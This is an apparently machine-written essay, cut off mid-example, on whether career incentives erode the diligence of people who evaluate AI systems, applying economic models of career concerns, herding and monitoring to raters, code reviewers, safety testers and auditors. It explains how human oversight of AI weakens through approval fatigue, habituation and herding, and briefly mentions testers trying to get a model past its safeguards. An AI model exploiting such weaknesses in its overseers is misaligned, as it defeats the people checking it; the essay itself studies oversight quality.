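# Career incentives and diligence over time among people who evaluate AI systems

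## Who evaluates AI systems, and what would it mean for them to become less diligent?

An evaluator of AI systems is anyone whose job or appointment is to judge such a system or its output. Evaluators range from students paid by the hour to compare chatbot answers to specialists who read a developer's confidential safety records. Developers train their models on evaluators' verdicts and consult them before a release. Regulators and customers rely on the verdicts because they cannot do the checking themselves. The people who use these verdicts rarely see the work behind them, so an approval given after an hour of reading looks the same as one given after a glance. Economists have long asked whether people in other occupations with this feature stay careful as they gain experience and standing. Answering the same question about AI evaluators first requires distinguishing several quite different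 changes that can look like carelessness.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Raters supply the human judgements that developers use in training. In a typical task, a rater reads a question, such as whether two common medicines are safe together, and marks the better of two answers. She can look up the medicines in ten minutes or pick the answer that sounds more confident in twenty seconds. Other raters label data, for example by marking a message as a threat or a picture as showing a cyclist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists labelling and feedback among the ways of keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in running an automated system.

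Programmers have become evaluators since AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, began to write software. A coding agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must accept before it enters the shared code. If the agent has rewritten the function that checks passwords, for example, a reviewer reads the altered lines, may comment on some of them, and then approves the change or asks for another attempt. Often the reviewer is also the person who wanted the change, which makes a careful review harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must pursue their own goal and police the agent at the same time, and who approve so many of its requests that they stop paying close attention, which the literature calls approval fatigue.

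Testers look for dangerous behaviour in a model. Some work for the developer and others for a public body such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, whose task is to test new models before and after their release (UK Government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, 2023). A tester might spend two weeks trying to persuade an unreleased model to help with a cyberattack despite its safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessors rarely get more than a few weeks and often get days, though tests by the British and American institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. When a tester finds nothing, it is especially hard to tell how much effort they made. The worst behaviour that a test uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst that the model can do, so a clean result may mean that the model is safe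 or that the tester tried two methods of attack where a more diligent one would have tried ten.

Third-party auditors judge the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, combined with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. ("Frontier" systems are those no more than a year behind the best.) They use "verify" to mean confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training, and "evaluate" to mean measuring or analysing something more broadly. They write that auditing in this full sense does not yet exist. The closest work comes from groups such as METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR reviewed the developer Anthropic's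 report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, examining the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. METR has been wary of calling its work auditing. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in 2024, before that review, that the organisation had not meant to claim "to have audited anything".

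These groups differ in how closely their work can be monitored. A labelling platform can time a rater to the second, although time on a page is a poor measure of attention. For outside testers and auditors, the public usually has only the system card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model. Brundage and colleagues found that such documents often leave out the method and sometimes the evaluator's name.

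### Effort, skill and judgement quality

*Effort* is the time and attention that an evaluator puts into a case. *Skill* is what the evaluator can find with a given amount of effort. *Diligence* is effort relative to what the case requires. *Judgement quality* is how often the evaluator is right, counting both missed faults and false alarms as errors. An employer who checks results learns about judgement quality, which depends on both effort and skill, but does not observe either directly.

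A small example shows how much this can conceal. Suppose an evaluator checks 400 answers a month, 80 of which contain a fault, and never raises a false alarm. Each reading of an answer takes ten minutes and catches a fault with probability *p*, regardless of earlier readings. After reading each answer *n* times, the evaluator has found, on average, a share 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of the faults. Over five years the evaluator's skill improves, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.75.

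| | Chance of catching a fault per reading | Readings per answer | Faults found | Faults missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.50 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 5% |
| Fifth year | 0.75 | 1 | 60 | 20 | 5% |
| Fifth year, with first-year effort | 0.75 | 2 | 75 | 5 | 1.25% |

The error rate stays at 5 per cent, and an employer who tracks errors sees a steady worker. Yet effort has halved, and 15 faults a month now get through that the old habits would have caught. (The true number would be smaller, since a person who overlooks something once tends to overlook it again.)

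Whether diligence has also fallen depends on how many readings the answers require. If each missed fault causes six hours of repair work later, another reading of all 400 answers, which takes 4,000 minutes, is worth doing when it takes less than six hours per fault caught. In the first year, a second reading catches 20 more faults, at three hours and twenty minutes each, and a third would catch 10, at nearly seven hours each. In the fifth year, a second reading catches 15, at about four and a half hours each, and a third would catch fewer than four. Two readings are therefore right in both years. The experienced evaluator does only one, half of what is required, but the shortfall doesn't show in the error rate, which has stayed stable.

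Evaluators do not necessarily become more skilled over time. Faults may become harder to see as systems improve, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes the abilities an overseer needs. An evaluator can then make more mistakes while working as hard as before.

### Why a rising approval rate proves little

Evaluators' errors are often unknown because nobody has the correct answers to compare their judgments with. Researchers and managers usually track the share of cases an evaluator approves instead. If that share rises year after year, they naturally suspect that the evaluator has begun approving cases without checking them carefully.

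The fifth-year evaluator in the table rejects 60 of 400 answers and approves 85 per cent. The next year the evaluator rejects only 30, and the approval rate rises to 92.5 per cent. The developer may have improved the system so that only 40 answers contain faults, and the evaluator, reading as carefully as before, catches 30 and misses 10. Or the system may be no better, and the evaluator, now reading only half of each answer, catches 30 of 80 faults and misses 50. To tell these cases apart, the employer would need a measure of the answers themselves, such as faults it has planted, a second judge who does not know the first verdict, or a record of what broke afterwards. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Habituation at the Gate* that programmers approved more of AI agents' code as they reviewed more of it, but they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

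Even proof that an evaluator's effort has dropped would not show that diligence has dropped. When the faults in the example fall from 80 to 40, a second reading catches only seven or eight more. Finding each one takes almost nine hours, while repairing a missed fault takes six, so one reading is now enough. An evaluator who drops from two readings to one for this reason shows *trust calibration*, a change in checking that the observed reliability of the system justifies. The evaluator is still as diligent as before, because the work now requires less effort. *Habituation* is a fall in attention that comes from repetition, whether or not the evidence supports it. The two look alike as long as the system is good. If it gets worse, a calibrated evaluator who notices the change goes back to reading twice, while a habituated one continues to read once.

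Declining diligence is hard to notice. If an evaluator starts reading only half of each answer and finds 30 faults instead of 60, the records look the same as if the system had improved. An evaluator who has become inattentive may therefore sincerely believe that the system is reliable enough to need less checking, so asking evaluators why they check less will not establish whether the system improved or they became less diligent.

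### Averages when people leave

Another weakness of comparing newer and more experienced evaluators is that people don't leave at random. Suppose half of a group of 100 raters find 90 per cent of faults and the other half find 60 per cent, for an average of 75. If 40 of the careful raters move to better jobs, the average among the remaining 60 drops to 65, and experience appears to have made raters careless even though none of them has changed. If the platform instead dismisses 40 of the weaker raters, the average rises to 85. Every remaining rater could then slip by five points and the group would still look better than it did at the start.

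The usual remedy is to compare each person's work with their own earlier work. This controls for the changing mix of people, but the result describes only those who stayed. In the data that Yu and colleagues used, 2,494 people had reviewed agents' code, and only 400 had done so ten times or more. Some of the others may have had little occasion to do it again. But if some stopped because they thought the code was bad, the repeat reviewers would be those most inclined to trust it, and their growing approval would be weaker evidence about reviewers in general.

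### Three clocks

"Over time" can mean at least three things for an evaluator, who may be far along in one but not another. *Exposure* is the number of cases of one kind the evaluator has already judged. *Relationship tenure* is how long the evaluator has worked with the same client or developer. *Career stage* is how far the evaluator is through working life, and therefore how much future pay still depends on present results. A 23-year-old rater who has compared 20,000 pairs of answers in six months has high exposure but is just starting a career. A 58-year-old security engineer who joined a testing team last month is late in a career but has little exposure.

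Each of the usual explanations for declining care depends on a different measure of time. Habituation depends on exposure, since repetition dulls attention. Closeness to a client depends on the length of the relationship, as the auditor comes to like the people or depend on their business and becomes slower to doubt them. Career concerns, the incentive to work hard now because results shape what future employers believe about one's ability, depend on career stage and should weaken as retirement approaches.

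Choosing the right remedy depends on knowing whether diligence declines with relationship tenure, career stage, or habituation. Rotation, a rule that replaces an evaluator after a fixed period, resets relationship tenure but not career stage. It helps against habituation only if the evaluator's next cases are of a different kind. For example, a reviewer who moves from one team's pull requests to another's has a new client but still does the same routine work.

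With more exposure, evaluators learn where faults tend to be, and auditors who work with a client for a long time learn how its systems work, so the same months that might dull their attention also build their skill. Meanwhile, developers replace the models. For one person, exposure, time with the client and calendar time all increase together, so data on that person alone can't separate their effects. Comparing two reviewers who started a year apart is more useful, because on any given day they face the same model with different amounts of exposure.

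### A young occupation

The organisations that test and review the most capable AI systems are recent, though people labelled data for machine learning long before anyone spoke of frontier AI. Apollo Research (2023), a London group that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, announced itself on 29 May 2023. The UK Government opened the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center and announced on 4 December 2023 that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit. It describes 2023 as its first full year of operation. AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier developers, launched in January 2026. Its co-founder Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not "trying to be the auditors exactly".

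Nobody can therefore have spent much more than four years at any of these places, and no study can yet have followed a frontier AI evaluator through a career. Relationships with developers are even shorter. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and its fifth in November 2026. Exposure to cases builds up faster, because a rater or code reviewer can get through hundreds in a few months, and it is the only measure of time for which direct evidence about AI evaluators has begun to accumulate. Comparing a 60-year-old tester with a 25-year-old who also started two years ago would hold time in the field constant while varying the length of the career ahead, but the older tester also brings decades of skill from other work. The available records on the effects of long tenure and of a whole working life come from older occupations, such as patent examination and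 financial auditing.

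## Why would career incentives make effort fall over time?

The economic theory of career incentives began with company managers. Shareholders who own small stakes in many firms have little reason to watch any one manager, and a manager who slacks still collects the agreed wage. In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, Fama (1980) argued that the labour market can discipline such a manager anyway. Employers treat a manager's successes and failures as evidence of talent when they set later wages, so slacking this year eventually lowers the manager's pay. Fama called this "full ex post settling up". He thought the same force acted on outside auditors, whose welfare, he wrote, depends largely on their reputation.

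The argument works only if employers are unsure of the manager's talent and that talent is likely to change, so that recent results are worth looking at. Employers must also use those results rationally, and the effect on later wages must be large enough to outweigh the appeal of slacking. Fama admitted that this last condition "amounts to assuming the desired result", so he worked out an example in which it holds.

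In the example, a manager's expected output drifts randomly from year to year, each year's result measures it with some error, and the interest rate is zero. After each result, employers move the wage a fixed fraction of the way towards it, say 27 per cent. A manager whose slacking costs the firm $100 earns $27 less the next year, about $20 less the year after, $14 less the year after that, and so on until the losses add up to $100. Changing jobs doesn't avoid the loss, because the next firm sees the same record.

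The sum reaches $100 only if the manager keeps working. A manager five years from retirement repays $79, and one two years from retirement repays only $47. Fama recognised that this incentive weakens near the end of working life. He also thought it could be more than strong enough at the start. For example, the quality of one article can matter more to a young economist's reputation than to the article's publisher. He wrote that how much settling up happens is an empirical issue.

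### Effort when ability is fixed

Fama had no explicit model of a worker choosing how much hidden effort to make. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper that first appeared in 1982, supplied one, and found that Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow conditions. In each period,

output = ability + effort + noise.

Ability here is close to an evaluator's skill, and noise is everything besides ability and effort that affects the result, such as luck or measurement error. Employers see output but not ability, effort or noise. Workers don't know their own ability either, and start with the same beliefs about it as employers. Employers pay in advance, without bonuses, and competition pushes the wage up to the output they expect, which is expected ability plus expected effort. If everyone knew a worker's ability exactly, today's work couldn't change tomorrow's wage, and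 a self-interested worker would make no effort.

Employers can't see effort, but they understand the worker's incentives and can calculate how much effort to expect. They subtract that amount from the output and treat the rest as a noisy measure of ability. If the worker secretly does one unit more than employers expect, output is one unit higher, and they attribute part of the extra output to ability.

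How much weight employers give a new result depends on how much they already know. Economists measure certainty by precision, which is one divided by the variance. If employers' belief has precision *h* before a result arrives, and a single result has precision *k*, the result gets a weight of *k*/(*h* + *k*). Every result adds *k* to the precision of the belief, so the next result gets less weight. If *h* starts at 1 and *k* is 1, the first result gets a weight of 1/2, the fifth 1/6, the tenth 1/11 and the twentieth 1/21.

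In a two-period career, the only incentive for effort is its effect on the second-period wage. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) show that first-period effort equals the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and noise, which is one half when the two variances are equal. Effort is zero in the second period because there is no later wage to influence.

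A longer career has more wages to influence. When ability is fixed and both precisions start at 1, employers' estimate is a simple average of all past results, with their initial belief counting as one extra result. An additional unit of output in period *t* therefore raises the wage in each later period *s* by 1/*s*. Suppose that the worker values a wage one period away at 0.9 of a wage today, and that effort of *a* costs *a*²/2, so that a little more effort costs *a* per unit. The worker goes on adding effort until its cost matches the value of all the wage increases it will bring:

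*a*ₜ = 0.9/(*t* + 1) + 0.9²/(*t* + 2) + 0.9³/(*t* + 3) + …

In the first period the terms are 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 and so on, and they add up to about 1.56. Effort falls to 0.80 in period 5, 0.53 in period 10 and 0.32 in period 20, and continues towards zero. The efficient level is 1 in every period, because one more unit of effort always adds one unit of output, and its disutility to the worker equals that gain when *a* is 1. The worker does too much in the first three periods and too little from the fourth onwards.

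These figures depend on where the sum starts. Holmström's printed formula starts with the current period, which would give 2.56, 1.00, 0.63 and 0.37. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, pointed out that this must be a mistake, because employers have already paid the current wage when the worker chooses how hard to work, so effort can only affect wages from the next period on. Heinsalu also corrected some other slips in the derivation and concluded that Holmström's results remain qualitatively the same.

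Working extra hard early on doesn't make newcomers look more able, because employers expect effort of 1.56 from them and allow for it when they judge the results. But a newcomer who put in only 1.00 would look less able than they really were. Holmström compared the situation to a rat race. The same logic explains why effort later falls sharply even if the worker's character and the value of the work stay the same. After 20 results, employers are confident about the worker's ability, and one poor result barely changes their estimate of it.

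Approaching retirement is a separate reason for effort to fall. The figures above assume a career with no end. If the career lasts 20 periods, effort is 1.51 in the first, 0.73 in the fifth, 0.41 in the tenth, 0.21 in the fifteenth and zero in the last. Because the length of the public record also matters, two evaluators of the same age can have quite different incentives if one has a long record and the other has just entered the field.

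Holmström thought the pattern matched everyday observation. He also cited a study by Medoff and Abraham in which younger employees tended to be more productive than older ones in the same job category, but he called the evidence "not overwhelmingly strong". The study is evidence about effort only if we assume that firms place equally able people in the same jobs.

### Effort when ability keeps changing

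Employers can learn someone's ability almost perfectly only if it stays the same. In the second version of the model, ability shifts by a random amount after every period, so old results go out of date and employers never become certain. Their uncertainty settles at a level where each new result removes as much uncertainty as the latest shift added.

From then on, a new result always gets the same weight, which depends on the ratio *r* of the variance of the shifts in ability to the variance of the noise. Let μ be the weight that employers keep on their old belief. Holmström showed that

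μ = 1 + *r*/2 − √(*r*²/4 + *r*).

The weight on the latest result is 27 per cent (μ = 0.73) when the variance of the shifts is a tenth of the noise variance, and 62 per cent when the two variances are equal.

An extra unit of output raises the next wage by 1 − μ, and in each later period a share μ of the previous period's increase remains. With a discount factor of β, these increases are worth β(1 − μ)/(1 − βμ) in total, and effort settles at that level. For β = 0.9, this is about 0.71 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. The table applies the corrected formulas to a worker about whom employers start with a precision of 1, as before.

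| Period | Effort if ability is fixed | Effort if the variance of ability shifts is a tenth of the noise variance | Effort if the two variances are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

If a worker's ability is fixed, they put in the most effort at the start, because a good first impression lasts, and the least by period 10. If their ability changes, a good impression soon fades, so they always have a reason to renew it.

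Fama's claim is a limiting case here. If the worker doesn't discount the future, the formula gives an effort of exactly 1, however small the shifts in ability are. Heinsalu notes that total utility is then infinite, so the worker's best choice isn't strictly defined. With any discounting, settled effort stays below the efficient level and can't exceed the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example.

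Changing ability also means that approaching retirement reduces effort mainly in the last few periods of a career. Employers soon disregard each result anyway, so having fewer periods left barely reduces its value until retirement is close. In the 0.71 case, a worker's effort is 0.70 with ten paid periods left, 0.62 with five, and 0.24 with one.

This may apply to people who test AI systems. Developers keep replacing the systems, and a tester who was good at talking a chatbot past its safeguards may be poor at following an agent through hours of work on a computer. If past success is a poor guide to present ability, employers have to keep looking at recent results, and the career incentive should last longer than it would in an occupation where the work changes little. This is an inference from the model, since nobody appears to have measured either variance for AI evaluators. It also assumes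 that new systems affect some testers' abilities more than others'. If a new system reduced every tester's ability by the same known amount, employers would lower all their estimates equally and have nothing new to learn about anyone.

Labelling pictures of cyclists is probably closer to the case of fixed ability. The task is stable, and a platform that mixes in pictures with known answers can learn a labeller's accuracy within weeks. Any career incentive to impress the platform should fade just as quickly.

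### When effort rises with experience

In the last column of the table, effort rises from 0.70 in the first period to 0.82 in the second and then to about 0.85. Employers' estimate of a newcomer's ability starts with a precision of 1, but ability changes so fast that they can't sustain more than 0.62. They give the first result a weight of only one half, and the weight grows as their early knowledge goes out of date. Holmström regarded falling effort as the normal case, because employers usually know least about beginners. An exception might be a security engineer with a long public record who moves into AI testing, where it is unclear how much of the old skill will carry over.

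Effort can also rise because of how it combines with ability. In Holmström's main model the two are added together, so an hour of extra care is worth the same from an able worker as from a weak one. In real evaluation, the value of extra care usually depends on ability. An evaluator who catches half of all faults on each reading will find 20 more on a second reading of 80 faulty answers, while one who catches three quarters will find 15 more. Holmström also considered a case in which output is ability multiplied by effort. In that case, workers whom employers think able put in more effort than is efficient, and those whom employers think weak put in less.

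*Career concerns with exponential learning* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2017) departs further from the original model by assuming that only an able worker can succeed, that effort makes success come sooner, and that a single breakthrough proves that the worker is able. Until a breakthrough comes, effort first rises with seniority and then falls. Competing employers who expect a worker to try hard in mid-career have to pay for that effort in advance, whether or not it succeeds. Early effort is low because the worker can expect good wages later even without a breakthrough, which makes achieving one now less urgent. Effort falls towards the end because too little time is left to enjoy the recognition that a breakthrough brings.

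The personnel records of one American firm partly fit this account. The real wages of junior managers who had not been promoted within eight years rose at first and later fell, as they do in the model. But the records cover wages, not effort, and Bonatti and Hörner accept that there may be other explanations. Their model seems a better guide than Holmström's to a tester who spends months looking for one serious flaw, while Holmström's is closer to the situation of a rater whose accuracy a platform can score every week.

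Effort may also build ability. In Holmström's model, a worker learns nothing from working hard, but an evaluator who reads carefully learns where faults tend to occur. Camargo and Pastorino (2012), in *Career concerns*, show that the standard results can fail when effort builds ability. The incentive to work need not fall over time, it may be weaker when talent is more uncertain, and measuring output more precisely can weaken it further. Age still matters, because a person close to retirement has little time to use a new skill. Camargo, Lange and Pastorino (2022), in *On the Role of Learning, Human Capital, and Performance Incentives for Wages*, estimated from the pay of managers in a service firm that people learn by doing and that new skill is worth most early in a career.

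### Do the assumptions hold for evaluators?

The most important assumption is that employers see results, even if imperfectly. When the noise in those results has the same variance as the shifts in ability, effort settles at 0.85. It settles at 0.71 when the noise has ten times that variance, and at 0.46 when it has a hundred times. If employers never learn whether an evaluator was right, there is no career incentive from the first day, and so no reason to expect effort to fall. Many AI evaluators work in conditions closer to this last case, because a fault they miss may surface months later in a form that nobody traces back to them, or may never surface.

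For career incentives to work, the output employers see must also be the evaluator's own. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models early-career workers who can buy AI output and submit it as theirs without firms being able to tell. A worker who buys it works less than she would if firms could see what she had done herself, provided her own output is worth more to her career than the AI output costs. The paper isn't about evaluators, but a rater who asks a chatbot to write her verdicts is in much the same position. If the result carries over, AI help would weaken the incentive to work hard early in a career, when Holmström's fixed-ability model makes it strongest.

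*Performance Manipulation* (2026) models a contest in which people of different ability divide their effort between creative work and mechanical work that AI makes easier. Beyond some level of AI capability, mechanical work is so effective that everyone turns to it, performing well takes able people at least as much effort as it takes others, and results no longer show who is able. Below that level, results still show who is able, and data from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, fit this case. The abler participants put in almost 50 per cent more creative effort than the others and no more mechanical effort. The loss of this signal is so far a theoretical result, but if it happened in evaluation work, employers would have no reason to reward good results with higher wages.

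In Holmström's model, employers compete for workers, so a worker who looks more able gets the full benefit in pay. If an employer passed on only half of any increase in its estimate of the worker's ability, effort would also halve. With the cost of effort used above, it would fall from 0.71 to about 0.35 in the slower of the two cases of changing ability. A platform that pays every rater the same amount per task passes on nothing, so its raters' only career incentives are the hope of better work elsewhere and the fear of dismissal. The market for audits of frontier AI developers has few buyers, which is another reason to doubt that auditors there get the full benefit.

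Performance pay could in principle replace career incentives as they fade. Economists had therefore expected it to become more important with experience, but Camargo and colleagues found that its share of managers' pay, about 4 per cent on average, eventually declines. Bonuses and career incentives can also interact. In *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025), a project's chance of success depends on the worker's effort and ability, and effort can change how much employers learn about ability from the outcome. The worker's incentive to make an effort therefore depends on how much effort employers believe workers make. For instance, if employers assumed that most testers barely try, they would learn almost nothing about a tester from a report that found no problems, and a tester who knew this would gain little by trying. To be sure of getting effort, a firm must set the bonus high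 enough to motivate workers even when employers' beliefs make career incentives weakest.

Finally, Holmström's worker dislikes every unit of effort, whereas many evaluators take some pride in doing the job properly. Heinsalu showed mathematically that if a worker doesn't mind effort up to some level, effort tends towards that level instead of zero as the career incentive fades. One can read this as a simple model of intrinsic motivation. Suppose an evaluator gladly makes an effort of 0.3, and dislikes effort beyond that as much as the original worker dislikes effort beyond zero. In the fixed-ability example, effort then starts at 1.86 and falls to 0.62 by period 20, though it never drops below 0.3. Because the evaluator doesn't mind the first 0.3, the efficient level also rises, from 1 to 1.3, so the shortfall in period 20 is 0.68, the same as without intrinsic motivation. Intrinsic motivation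 would close that gap only if the evaluator cared about the harm a missed fault does to other people, and so kept reading after it stopped being pleasant.

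## Do the same models hold for people whose output is a judgement?

A worker in Holmström's model who wants to look more capable can only work harder. An evaluator's output is a judgement, so she can also choose the verdict that most helps her reputation. A tester whose results suggest that a model is dangerous can still write that it seems safe, and few people will be able to know what she found.

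Employers also learn late, if at all, whether a verdict was right. Suppose that only one missed fault in five is ever discovered, three years after the verdict. An evaluator who values next year's pay at 0.9 of this year's then has about 15 per cent (0.2 × 0.9³) of the incentive to avoid misses that she would have if every miss were discovered immediately. False alarms are probably discovered much faster, since a developer whose system fails a test has good reason to dispute the result. Until the truth is known, employers have to judge an evaluator by what they can see, such as whether she agrees with her colleagues and how often she changes her mind. Economists have studied how people behave when they know that employers judge them this way.

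### Agreeing with the last verdict

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, asked why managers copy each other's investments even when their own information favors a different choice. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. A smart manager has useful information and a dumb one has only noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is smart. Both managers care only about looking smart to future employers.

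The model assumes that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, because they see the same evidence, while dumb ones err at random. If both managers make an investment that fails, employers may attribute the failure to something no smart person could have foreseen. A manager who fails alone looks dumb. The second manager therefore copies the first. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, calls this sharing the blame.

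Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that people will copy each other even if their errors are unrelated. Their argument applies easily to testers. Suppose two testers examine an AI model in turn, and everyone starts out 55 per cent sure it is safe. Half of all testers are able and get the right result 90 per cent of the time. The other half are right 50 per cent of the time, so a tester of unknown ability is right 70 per cent of the time. The first tester gets and reports the result "safe", which raises everyone's confidence to 74 per cent. The second tester then gets the result "dangerous", which cancels out the first and returns his own confidence to 55 per cent.

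If employers take his report at face value, they will put the chance that he is able at 64 per cent if he turns out right and 17 per cent if he turns out wrong. Reporting "safe" gives him an expected reputation of 0.43, and reporting the danger gives him 0.38, so he reports "safe". Employers who understand his position learn nothing about him from his report. Readers who don't understand it see two passes and may be 87 per cent confident that the system is safe, as they should be after two honest passes. Here they should be only 74 per cent confident.

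The harm depends on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model does twice as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, release is worthwhile at 74 per cent confidence that the model is safe but a mistake at 55. The second tester has then let through a model that his own result should have stopped. If the first tester had reported danger, the second would have reported honestly whatever he found. Only bad results go unreported in this example, because opinion leaned towards "safe" from the start.

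A better reputation would have made the tester more honest. If employers think he is 80 per cent likely to be able, his result is right 82 per cent of the time. With the same pair of results, he would put the chance that the model is safe at only 38.5 per cent, and reporting the danger would then be best for both his reputation and the public.

Correlated errors matter only when the two verdicts start out exactly equally likely. Two conflicting results then give the second tester no reason to prefer either verdict, so the prospect of sharing the blame leads him to agree with the first tester. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that Scharfstein and Stein had in effect considered only this case. They also show that if enough people judge one after another, copying is certain to begin eventually, whatever the starting odds.

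### Bold newcomers and stubborn veterans

In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about newcomers. In their model, a manager makes decisions on one project over time and wants to appear to be a fast learner. Early on, he exaggerates the importance of what he has learned. Later he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information calls for it.

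The reason is easiest to see by asking what honest people of different ability would do. Suppose that evaluators score the risk of a system, that the true scores of such systems vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that each evaluator gets one new piece of evidence a year. The errors in an able evaluator's evidence have a standard deviation of 5 points, and those in a weak evaluator's evidence have one of 20. If both give the evidence the weight it deserves, their scores typically move by these amounts:

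| | Able evaluator | Weak evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| First score, distance from 50 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| Change in the second year | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Change in the third year | 1.8 | 3.1 |

An able evaluator has good evidence from the start, so her first judgement is bold and she has little left to learn, whereas a weak evaluator should start cautiously and keep revising. Anyone who wants to look able will therefore give a bold first score and change it as little as possible. An evaluator who discovers in the third year that her score was badly wrong has to choose between correcting it and looking competent.

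Prendergast and Stole stress that the result comes purely from employers' learning about competence and doesn't depend on the shape of the rewards. They relate it to psychologists' work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with one's past choices. People often reduce that discomfort by explaining away the conflicting evidence, so a career motive and a psychological one may produce the same stubbornness.

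Stubbornness could also reduce effort, although the model is about decisions rather than effort. An evaluator who won't change her verdict gains little from reading new evidence carefully. If she declared a family of AI models harmless two years ago, finding a problem in the next test report would embarrass her.

### What security analysts do

Security analysts forecast companies' earnings, usually for a brokerage house. These theories are convenient to test on analysts because companies later publish their actual earnings and each forecast can be compared with the consensus of other analysts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, used experience as a stand-in for career concerns, assuming that newcomers have more to prove. They examined how forecasts varied with experience and which analysts lost their jobs.

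Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. This fits Holmström's model, in which employers give more weight to a newcomer's results. Bold forecasts, those far from the consensus, also put newcomers' jobs at greater risk, even after Hong and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Newcomers accordingly stayed closer to the consensus than older analysts, published their forecasts later and revised them more often.

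The timid newcomers fit a herding model and contradict Prendergast and Stole's prediction that newcomers would exaggerate. The penalty for boldness also helps to choose between the two explanations of herding. If forecasters' errors are unrelated, employers should care only about accuracy, so disagreeing with others should bring no extra penalty. A penalty that remains after controlling for accuracy looks more like blame-sharing. It could also mean that the accuracy measure misses something employers notice, in which case boldness is only a sign of poor work.

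The finding that veterans seldom revise their forecasts fits Prendergast and Stole's model. But an analyst who has stopped trying would also revise less often, and the forecasts don't show how much work went into them. Veterans also publish earlier, which is some evidence against idleness, since it is easier to wait and copy. Still, evidence about what people say can establish very little about their diligence.

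*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) also found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced, had a good record of accuracy or worked at larger brokerages, and less likely if they followed many industries. Such comparisons can't easily separate reputation from the ability that earned it. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* comes closer to separating them by comparing analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. The results support a model in which people with strong reputations herd less because they trust their own information more and can better survive a mistake.

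*Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* gives more direct evidence of stubbornness. It follows analysts whose quarterly forecast was far from the consensus and turned out to be wrong. They moved their full-year forecast less in the direction of the surprise than analysts who had been close to the consensus, after allowing for differences in the size of the original error. The comparison doesn't show whether they were protecting their reputations or had persuaded themselves that they would be right in the end.

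Employers may also want something other than the truth. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage, but that among equally accurate forecasters, the optimistic ones were more likely to move up. When an analyst's own employer had underwritten the stock, meaning that it had handled the sale of the shares, job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The same was true during the stock market mania of the time. Career incentives encourage whatever the employer rewards, so an evaluator whose employer profits from favourable verdicts may have strong career concerns and still no reason to look harder for faults.

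### A monitor who finds nothing

Marinovic and Szydlowski (2020), in *Monitoring with Career Concerns*, study whether an evaluator keeps the ability to find anything. Their monitor, who might be an auditor, a regulator or a company director, watches a firm that profits from manipulation, such as false accounting. Only a good monitor can detect manipulation, and neither she nor the firm knows whether she is good. A good monitor who doesn't invest in keeping up with the firm may permanently become a bad one at any moment. When she detects manipulation, she earns a reward, the firm pays a penalty and the relationship ends.

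Let *p* be the probability that both sides give to her being good, which serves as her reputation. The firm chooses a level of manipulation *m*, and the monitor chooses a level of investment *e*, each between 0 and 1. A good monitor detects full manipulation at a rate λ, and neglected skill disappears at a rate γ. As long as she detects nothing, *p* falls at the rate

λ*p*(1 − *p*)*m* + γ*p*(1 − *e*).

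The first term is how much a lack of detections counts against the monitor. If the firm is manipulating, a good monitor would probably have caught it by now, so each further month without a detection makes it more likely that she is a bad one. If the firm is behaving, there is nothing to catch, so a lack of detections is no evidence either way. The second term is the loss of skill when she doesn't invest.

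Suppose that λ is 1 a year, so that a good monitor takes a year on average to catch a firm that manipulates all the time, and that γ is 0.2, so that neglected skill lasts five years on average. Her reputation then falls at these yearly rates:

| Reputation *p* | Firm manipulates, monitor invests | Firm behaves, monitor doesn't invest | Firm manipulates, monitor doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
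| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

To work out what each side does, suppose also that manipulation earns the firm 1 a year and detection costs it 5. Suppose the monitor's reward is 2, her investment costs 0.05 a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent.

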